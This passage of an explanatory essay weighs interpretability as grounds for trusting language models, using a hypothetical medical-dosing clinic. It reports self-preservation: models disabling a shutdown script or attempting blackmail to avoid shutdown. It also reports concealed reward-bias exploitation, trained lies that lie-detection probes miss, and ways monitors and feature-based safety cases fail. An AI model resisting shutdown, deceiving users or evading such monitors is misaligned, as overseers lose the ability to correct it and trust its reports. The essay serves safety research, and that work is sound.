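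Smith doubts that every feature has a label of this kind. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a language model has something similar, nobody could work out what it is for from any collection of texts. A feature's role can also depend on the circuit that uses it. When Smith studied how small models match verbs to singular or plural nouns, several features seemed to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. Across all texts, many of the same features seemed to represent something much more specific. Both descriptions were useful, but a list that gives each feature one label would have to leave one of them out.

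### Harm without a recognisable feature

Smith's most general argument concerns the assumption that a model must have a feature for everything it knows or aims at. He distinguishes a weak version of the idea that features are directions, in which models represent some or many features this way, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all features this way. He thinks the evidence supports the weak version well. Enumerative safety depends on the strong version and on the assumption that people can understand each feature on its own.

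Smith takes the alternative from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through the way it is disposed to behave, without containing anything that stands for it. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move also takes rules and habits, which can't all be pictures too. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reason for that choice may not be stored anywhere in the program. Bacteria behave in ways that spread their genes, and nobody supposes that they contain a representation of that goal.

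The clinic's model could slightly underdose girls because of thousands of small regularities in its training text, each involving only a particular drug or turn of phrase. An auditor who searched the list of features for "give girls less" would find nothing, but a pharmacist who compared doses for girls and boys would find the pattern. The same might be true of a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

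This argument doesn't show that today's language models have tacit goals, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside one. Deliberate deception may well require explicit representations, because the model has to keep track of what is true while saying something else. But researchers would have to establish that each kind of harm requires explicit representations, and they can't do that from the list of features.

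### How defenders reply

Most people who work on sparse autoencoders can accept much of this. Smith, who was working on them when he wrote the essay, says that the weak version of the hypothesis is enough to make sparse autoencoders useful. He distinguishes finding examples of worrying behaviour from guaranteeing that there are none. An incomplete list of features can be used to find examples.

Some of the faults may also be fixable. One newer design trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that a small set of general items has to work well without the narrower ones, which reduces absorption. Attribution graphs already give a better idea of what each feature does. Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition. It appeared and disappeared abruptly in their toy networks, so they thought it might be possible to eliminate it, though the models would probably perform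 much worse. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues come close to this approach, and they are very inefficient.

The most direct reply to the complaint about activations is to take apart the weights instead. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method that writes a network's weights **W** as a sum of components,

**W** = **P**₁ + **P**₂ + … + **P**ₖ.

Each component is the same size as the full set of weights. Training shapes the components so that they add up to the original weights, only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. In the clinic's model, one component might multiply the patient's weight by the dose per kilogram, and it would be needed for every prescription. An autoencoder might have listed hundreds of separate patient weights and doses instead.

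Because the components have to add up to the actual weights, no part of the network can be left off the list unnoticed, which is an advantage over a dictionary. The method also picks out units by what the network does with them. Braun and colleagues showed that it recovered the right mechanisms in toy networks where they knew the answer, but those networks were far smaller than any useful language model. Someone would still have to work out what each component does, which could be as hard as labelling features. A harmful tendency could also be spread over thousands of components that each look harmless.

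### A shorter list of what a model can put into words

An auditor may need to know only some of a model's features. Much of what a model represents is routine, such as parts of speech or the length of a line, whereas a plan to deceive the user would presumably involve something more like deliberate thought. If the features used in such reasoning formed a small, recognisable group, a list of those might be enough.

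Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim to have found a group of this kind. The paper appeared in July 2026 and mainly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they calculated how a tiny change in the activations **h** at one token *t* would affect the final layer at that token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

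**J**ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying a layer's activations by this matrix and applying the model's usual conversion to word scores gives a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to say. The averaging picks out words the model could say in many situations, whether or not it says them in this one. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix. Typically about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

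Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 similar questions.

They also checked whether these directions matter more than other places where the model stores the concept. For 90 questions, they found a direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the word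 directions. For this sort of reasoning, most of what matters for the answer seems to pass through a small part of the activations.

In another example, close to the clinic's concerns, a user says they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain has gone. While the model is still reading this sentence, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, it shows "safely" and "safe". If the lens showed "dangerous" and the clinic's model then recommended the dose without comment, the pharmacists would want to know.

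The lens also picked up things that models had been trained to hide. One model had been trained to exploit supposed biases in its training process and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even for requests like a simple multiplication, but never in a comparison model's. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. In 180 runs, it said the situation was a test 71% of the time and never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This is some evidence that recognising a test had been influencing its behaviour. But Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, warns that removing these directions may partly just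 stop the model from saying the words, which would itself affect what it does next. His review is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

The paper's experiments show why the shorter list isn't sufficient. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens unless someone asked for the count. An auditor who read only the lens would have been wrong about which language the model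 was about to write in, and wouldn't have known that it was counting.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the way people adjust their posture without noticing but are aware of planning a shopping trip. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a harmful habit might become so well practised that it never shows up in the lens, and they do not claim that watching these directions is enough.

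The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into separate digits, so there may be no token for an intermediate result such as 22, and presumably none for the clinic's 270. Swaps involving number words worked poorly even in Anthropic's experiments. When Nanda and two colleagues tried the method on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B, they confirmed what he considers the core claims but could not replicate the results for poetry and arithmetic. He suggests that the cause may be the weaker model or their own mistakes. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false alarms and miss some of what matters. He thinks sparse autoencoders probably capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones.

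The findings are good evidence that some features deserve more attention than others, but they don't support calling a model safe just because none of the features found look alarming.

### What a list would justify

Suppose researchers had a complete and correctly labelled list of features for the clinic's model, and the strong version of the hypothesis were true. The nurse could see which features were active when the model returned 270, and check that it had represented a child of 18 kilograms and the right drug. That would rule out some mistakes, such as reading pounds as kilograms. She still wouldn't know that the answer was correct, because the model could have combined the right features wrongly or learned an outdated dose. The pharmacists' record would again be better evidence of reliability on inputs like those tested.

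A complete list of a model's features would be most informative about what the model can't do with new kinds of input. If the list contained no feature that distinguishes newborns from older children, the clinic would know before opening the ward that the model makes no allowance for newborns. If the list did contain one, the clinic would still have to find out what the model does with it, and researchers would need to know the model's algorithm as well as its features to work that out.

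A complete list of features would most help support the claim that the model is not misleading its users. If the model couldn't represent that a request might be a test, it couldn't deliberately behave better when tested. Capable models do represent this, so researchers would need to show that the feature doesn't affect the doses or the accompanying warnings. That would require tracing circuits, as Elhage and colleagues foresaw.

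An incomplete list can't support a claim that a feature is absent. If the largest dictionary had no item for a London borough that the model could name, the lack of an item for deception wouldn't mean much. An incomplete list can still give people a reason to withdraw their trust. If a feature for "fake" or "secretly" is active while the model writes a routine reply, and an intervention confirms that it affects the reply, the clinic has learned something it might never have learned from 3,000 correct answers.

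## Knowing the mechanisms behind known failures

Engineers keep bridges open without knowing the condition of every grain of steel. They know the main ways bridges fail: metal cracks under repeated loads, joints rust, and floods wash the ground away from foundations. Because they know how each kind of damage develops, they know where to look for it and when to close the bridge. A similar standard for language models would require people to understand the main ways a model goes wrong and to watch for them while the model is in use, but not to explain the rest of the network.

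This standard requires less than a complete list of features but more than a record of test results. Suppose the clinic's pharmacists find that the model calculated an adult's dose for a baby. From the error alone, they know only that one dose was wrong. If researchers then discover that the model uses whichever weight appears last in the request, and that the last weight in this request was the mother's, the pharmacists know which other prescriptions are at risk. Without knowing how the model multiplies, they can search old requests for a second weight and have the software block new requests that contain one.

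### The pragmatic position

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted in December 2025, is the leading case for settling for partial understanding. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to think it had measured its progress badly. It kept making the reconstructions more accurate, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful.

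The team also had broader reasons for giving up on full reverse engineering. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now worries people, which usually involves a large model reasoning at length, using other software and taking many steps. The team also cites superposition, the way networks compensate for interventions, and the cost of models built to be readable.

Models have begun to do things that researchers could once only speculate about, such as behaving differently in tests, so researchers can now try out a method on a real example of the problem. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) calls this a proxy task, one that is measurable on today's models and stands in for the real goal, and recommends trying the simplest methods first. It cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a simple change to the activations did better than more complex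 methods.

One of the team's own investigations shows how little understanding may be enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when a message warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it seemed confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

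They removed a specific reason for distrust without looking at the model's activations. But their explanation covered only that model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The team is mainly arguing about how researchers should spend their time. They consider full reverse engineering one bet among several, and don't claim it is useless. Critics reply that the people who make the most important scientific discoveries can seldom say in advance what those discoveries will be good for. The team's argument supports a standard for trust only if people can identify the failures worth worrying about in time. The case for that assumption is strongest where researchers have worked out how a failure happens.

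### Why a model invents facts

Language models sometimes invent facts and state them confidently. Lindsey and colleagues found part of the reason in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks the model a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default. Other features become active for people and things the model has learned about, and these switch the default off. The model answered basketball when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

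They then activated the features that normally signal a known answer while the model was processing the question about Batkin, and it stopped declining and replied that he plays chess. The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It seems to have recognised his name, which switched off its default of declining, without being able to recall any of his papers.

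Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by members of the DeepMind team, used sparse autoencoders to study invented answers. They found features that seemed to be active only for entities the model could recall facts about, and others that seemed to be active only for unfamiliar entities. Google DeepMind reports that steering with these features could make models invent an answer instead of responding "I don't know", or respond "I don't know" to simple questions. These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they don't show what share of a model's invented facts it explains.

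Suppose the clinic's model works the same way, and a nurse asks it for the dose of a drug. If the drug's name never appeared in the training text, the default should hold and the model should say it can't give a dose. The danger is a drug whose name appeared often in that text but whose dose the model didn't learn. A new medicine might have been in the news for months because of its price, while only a few documents included its dosing table. The model would recognise the name, the default would switch off, and the nurse would get a number that suits some similar drug.

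The pharmacists' 3,000 prescriptions might contain no drug like this, because doctors seldom prescribe new medicines. Someone who knows the mechanism could list drugs whose names are common in news reports but rare in dosing tables, and test the model on those.

Monitoring the mechanism while the model is in use is harder. The recognition features are active both when the model has learned a drug's dose and when it makes one up, so they can't distinguish the two cases. The clinic would need another signal that shows whether the model has retrieved a dose for the drug. It would be easier to have the software refuse to give a dose for any drug that isn't in the handbook. Monitoring the mechanism would be more valuable for a general assistant, which has no such handbook.

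### How bad conduct spreads from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice on other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

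Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after this training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions that might bring out bad conduct, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether this made it misbehave.
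4. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

When Wang and colleagues subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models, the models misbehaved less. The strongest of the ten directions is active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concern sarcasm. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

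The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. With subtly wrong health advice, the test showed some misalignment once 25% of the examples were bad. If the clinic retrained its model on 6,000 old consultations and 300 of them (5%) contained subtly wrong advice, monitoring this feature might reveal a problem that ordinary questions would miss.

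Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models from three families. Steering with a single feature made Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features they picked at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

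Only 25 of the 126 features that Vetter and colleagues selected could induce misalignment, and how much a feature had changed during training didn't predict how effectively it did so. In two of the models, the features that caused misalignment most strongly failed to reverse it across different kinds of bad training. So knowing that a feature can cause a failure doesn't establish that it caused a particular failure.

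Intervening during training can get closer to the cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a model the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions for recklessness. Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A clinic that protected its model this way might find that the model hadn't learned the local prescribing rules. The result needs repeating, because it comes from a single independent researcher who tested one model with 14 billion parameters.

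Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was favourable, because they already knew what the bad behaviour looked like, it was easy to provoke, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. When they ranked features using the training data without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But to confirm that a feature causes bad behaviour, they needed questions that elicit that behaviour, and researchers don't have such questions for failures they haven't thought of.

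### Probes for deception

People can also watch for a failure before they understand its mechanism, as long as they have examples of it. For example, they can train a probe, like the one DeepMind's team used to recognise harmful requests. For deception, the examples are honest and dishonest replies. Labelling them takes care, because a false reply may be a mistake rather than a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

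Some researchers use pairs of examples that differ as little as possible. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), both examples in a pair contain the same reply, word for word, but different user messages. For instance, the user in one example tells the model to provide false information. Because the replies are identical, a probe trained on these pairs can't simply learn which words liars use.

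If **h** is the list of activations at one layer, a simple probe calculates a score

*s* = (*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ)/κ + *b*,

where κ is the typical size of the activations in that layer. Training changes only the probe's weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the language model as it is. With *y* = 1 for a lie and *y* = −1 for an honest reply, the loss for each example is

ln(1 + e^(−*ys*)).

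A lie with a score of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, but an honest reply with the same score adds about 2.13, so training raises the scores of lies and lowers those of honest replies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that score replies this way separately at six layers. Researchers then choose a threshold for flagging. *Censored LLMs* set it so that the probe would flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests.

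In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this rate of false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

Even at the higher figure, nearly all of the clinic's alarms would be false. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In 100 days the model writes 10,000 prescriptions, and the probe flags about 100 honest ones. It has a 73% chance of flagging the deceptive one, so fewer than one alarm in 130 would be real. Someone would have to check each alarm, which is feasible at about one a day but not for a service that answers millions of requests.

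The probes also do much worse on lies that models have been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it lets through, so guessing scores 0.5. When they prompted models to lie, two kinds of probe and a detector based on word probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. They then trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault. Some learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. They used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said they had no information when asked. On these trained lies, the three detectors scored only 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65.

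A language model that judged the chain of thought scored 0.82. That score overstates the judge's ability, because Cooney and colleagues had used the chain of thought to verify that their models were lying.

A likely reason for such drops is that a probe can learn to detect something that usually accompanies lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated some of these things from whether an answer was true. One test asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as (13), which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as [11], which follows it, so a probe that had learned to detect disobedience would call the correct answer a lie. The other tests made false answers more probable than true ones, or had the model play a character who believed something false.

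Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work, and each failed at least one of the three tests. Many also failed to flag falsehoods when a model was playing someone like a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count these falsehoods as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, though others would call them acting. They then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the right answer conflicts with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. That suggests better training data can remove known confusions, but they still consider current lie detection far from reliable.

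The more accurate a probe is, the more reassuring it is when it doesn't flag a reply. Suppose the clinic thinks a reply has a 10% chance of being deceptive. If the probe flags 85% of deceptive replies and clears 85% of honest ones, the chance falls to about 2% when the probe clears the reply. If both figures are 65%, the chance falls only to between 5 and 6%, and if both are 50%, it stays at 10%.

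*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends a portfolio of imperfect checks, because no single method is likely to be reliable enough. Two checks that each miss 30% of lies would together miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if both missed the same lies. Methods that use a model's internals may be worth having even when they are no more accurate than behavioural tests, because they may fail in different cases.

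### A safety case built on watched features

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) includes a plan for relying on such monitoring with a much more dangerous model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might be able to cause a catastrophe, though Anthropic had not yet defined it at the time. Roger Grosse, who wrote the post, imagines a developer who also can't rule out that the model could sabotage the tests and monitoring. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical.

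The developer first runs dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, on every layer. It looks for features related to concepts such as deception and secret agendas, partly by using a weaker model to label the features and partly by seeing which ones become active when someone instructs or steers the model to be misaligned. Staff then sort the results:

| | Moderate concern | High concern |
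|---|---|---|
| Example | Deception | Intent to carry out a harmful plan |
| In harmless use | May be active now and then | Should almost never be active |
| What happens when it is active | The user sees a warning, and the developer keeps a record if the user has agreed | The session ends, and researchers investigate if they are allowed to read it |

If high-concern features are active more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

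To check that this would work, the developer tests it on three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malicious AI. Some of the features of concern must be active whenever one of these models misbehaves, and none may be active in harmless situations. Switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour, as evidence that they help cause it. The developer also runs a contest in which one team builds misaligned models and another tries to catch them.

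The developer never uses the features in training, because that could teach the model to hide them. This rules out training against a feature for deception, which developers might want to do if they had one, but it keeps the monitoring independent of the methods meant to make the model safe.

Grosse thinks none of the three sketches in the post fully succeeds against the risk of sabotage. He lists several weaknesses in this one. A feature for intending harm would probably also be active when a model wrote dialogue for Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. The dictionary may lack an important feature, and features may change meaning during a long conversation. Real misalignment may also arise differently from the kinds developers know how to build.

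Goldowsky-Dill asked how a developer would find the features of high concern. By definition, they are almost never active in ordinary use, and a dictionary generally contains only features that were active in the text it learned from. The developer would therefore need examples of the model planning serious harm. It could instruct the model to behave badly, but it wouldn't want a model that carries out catastrophic plans on request. It could instead learn the features from a version without safety training, or from transcripts that someone else wrote, and hope that the same features would be active if the real model planned harm. Goldowsky-Dill thought a developer could gather enough evidence to think this likely but would struggle to become highly confident.

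Features of moderate concern are easier to find because models often lie harmlessly, for example when they play a dishonest car salesman. In reply to Goldowsky-Dill, the sketch's defenders agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem. They suggested looking for combinations, such as a feature for intending harm that is active while the features for fictional characters are not. That rule might exclude cases where the model is playing a character like Voldemort, but the developer would still need examples of a model really intending harm to test it on.

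The work on persona features is the closest anyone has come to carrying out part of this plan. It avoids Goldowsky-Dill's problem only because researchers can easily write bad advice and provoke its effects, whereas nobody can provoke a catastrophe to see which features are active.

### Which doubts this standard removes

Knowing the mechanisms behind known failures can rule out particular errors, but it seldom shows that the dose the model gives the nurse is correct. If the software has checked that the request contains only one weight and that the model has retrieved a dose for this drug, she has two fewer reasons to doubt the answer. The model may still have made an arithmetic mistake or learned an outdated dose.

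The pharmacists' test results remain the better evidence of how often the model is wrong on inputs like those they tested. Understanding the cause of a failure helps testers find rare errors that random sampling misses, because they can choose cases in which the failure should occur. They might need three million ordinary prescriptions to measure how often a tenfold overdose occurs, but perhaps only a few hundred requests containing two weights to check whether a particular cause of overdoses remains.

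Knowing the mechanism behind a failure also helps predict where that failure will occur on new kinds of input, but it doesn't help predict other failures. Before opening the ward for premature babies, the clinic could predict that requests there will often mention the mother's weight, and fix the problem this causes in advance. It could not predict a failure that occurs only with babies and that nobody has seen. Similarly, the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state allowed for the steady pressure of the wind, but not for the twisting motion that destroyed the bridge in 1940, four months after it opened.

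An alarm from a probe or a persona feature is a good reason to investigate whether the model is misleading its users, and a confirmed alarm is a good reason to stop using the model. A month without alarms is much weaker evidence, because it counts only against the kinds of deception on which researchers have tested the detector, and only to the extent that the detector caught them. In experiments by Cooney and colleagues, lies were hard to catch even though the researchers had trained the model to tell them.

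## Whether the unexplained part can be ignored

Nobody has fully explained a language model that people use, so anyone who relies on one relies partly on components whose purpose is unknown. Suppose researchers can account for 99.9% of how well the clinic's model performs, and everything they have explained is harmless. The pharmacists can conclude that the model never gives a tenfold overdose and never misleads the nurse only if nothing in the remaining 0.1% could cause either.

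In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), written in a personal capacity, Neel Nanda asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to show that it contains no mechanism for deception. He used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own internal processes. He still thinks that behavioural tests have this weakness, but he now thinks the argument overlooks equally serious weaknesses in interpretability. Finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but researchers who don't find one may have missed it.

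He also doubts that any method can make people highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He isn't certain of this, partly because AI systems may one day do interpretability research at a large scale, and he can't predict what that would achieve.

### What a score of 99.9% can hide

Causal scrubbing and similar tests change a model's internal activations in ways that an explanation says should not matter, then score the explanation by how much of the model's average performance remains. Rare faults barely affect that average, so these tests can easily miss them.

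Suppose one version of the clinic's model never gives a tenfold overdose, and another gives one on a single request in a million. Even if every overdose replaces a correct answer, the average accuracy of the two versions differs by at most 1/1,000,000. An explanation that leaves 0.1% of the accuracy unaccounted for has a gap of 1/1,000, which could contain a thousand separate faults of this size. Its score would be the same whether the gap contained all of them or none. An explanation that accounts for 99.99% of the accuracy still leaves room for a hundred such faults.

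A one-in-a-million fault would occur about once in 27 years at a clinic that writes 100 prescriptions a day, but ten times a day in a service that answers ten million requests a day. If somebody can trigger the fault on purpose by what they type, its rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it will happen.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's abilities. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant points out that even weak models get most of the way to a strong model's score, because much of predicting text involves grammar and common phrases. He estimates, though he says he should double-check the figure, that a model built from an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would be no better than GPT-3.5. The percentage is measured from a baseline that knows only how often words or pairs of words occur. The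 abilities GPT-4 has and GPT-3.5 lacks would then lie in the last 2%, so an explanation of 90% might leave out everything that could be dangerous.

Another participant replies that the difference probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, researchers could study those places first and ignore much of the rest. But they would have to find those places, and they can't do that from an average score.

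### Proofs that assume the worst

Researchers can also assume that the unexplained part does as much damage as possible, and work out what they can still guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of small networks into proofs of this kind. Each proof shows that a network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

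They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They worked by giving larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copying whatever they attended to.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but nobody could do the same for a language model. An explanation of how the network works makes shorter proofs possible. The attention layer outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. For example, if the network is right whenever 63 and a final 12 appear with only 9s, and whenever they appear with only 40s, it must also be right on the input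 9, 40, 63, 12. The researchers therefore had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. To shorten the proof further, they used more of the explanation and replaced exact calculations with rough limits.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
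| Use rough limits based on more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. The networks are just as accurate in the third row as in the first, so the fall to 70.2% reflects what the explanation leaves out and how roughly the proof accounts for the omitted part. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation guaranteed more.

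They also found that small unexplained errors can add up to a large one. Suppose 100 parts of the clinic's model each push the dose up or down by 0.1 milligrams, for reasons nobody understands. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 1 milligram. But a proof has to cover the case where they all push the same way, which makes the total 10 milligrams. For the baby who should get 13.5 milligrams, an error of 1 is negligible but an error of 10 is serious. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the worst-case error for a chain of three approximated matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

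Later work has applied the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learned to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and neither led to a useful guarantee. Using a new account, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, about three times faster than by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) returned to the network that adds numbers on a clock. The well-known explanation left out how one of the network's layers does its part, and the paper supplied this missing step with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation.

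This seems the most honest way to treat an unexplained part, because everything the explanation leaves out counts against it in the proof. But to rule out a fault on one input in a million, the clinic would need a guaranteed accuracy above 99.9999%. For a toy network that is almost never wrong, the best of the short proofs guaranteed only about 95%.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might make more progress by asking what the unexplained part typically does, rather than the worst it could do. ARC, which tried to explain the tiny AlgZoo networks completely, works on a version of this question. It wants to estimate how often a model will do something too rare to show up in any feasible test.

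*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling, tests the model on inputs where the fault is likely, then corrects for that choice of inputs. A failure on an input *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure, where *p*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) is how often it occurs in the test.

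Suppose that one request in a million to the clinic's model contains two body weights and also uses micrograms, and that the model gets half of these badly wrong. The pharmacists write a test of 10,000 requests in which the combination occurs once in 100. About 100 requests contain it, and the model fails on 50. The combination is 10,000 times more common in the test than in use, so each failure counts as 1/10,000. The estimated rate is

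50 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1/2,000,000,

which is correct, although the pharmacists would have needed millions of ordinary requests to see the fault even a few times.

Importance sampling works only if the testers can find inputs that cause the fault. It would not expose Hubinger's imagined model that behaves well until it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048. The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such inputs. In the version that did best, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's final activations on *n* ordinary inputs and split each into a part that pushes towards the rare output and a remainder. They then combined every first part with every remainder to make *n*² artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the rare output. With 65,536 inputs, this makes more than four billion combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they may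 not be.

They tested both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token when its input was a random string, such as a jumble of English words. They measured the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model more than four billion times. They allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

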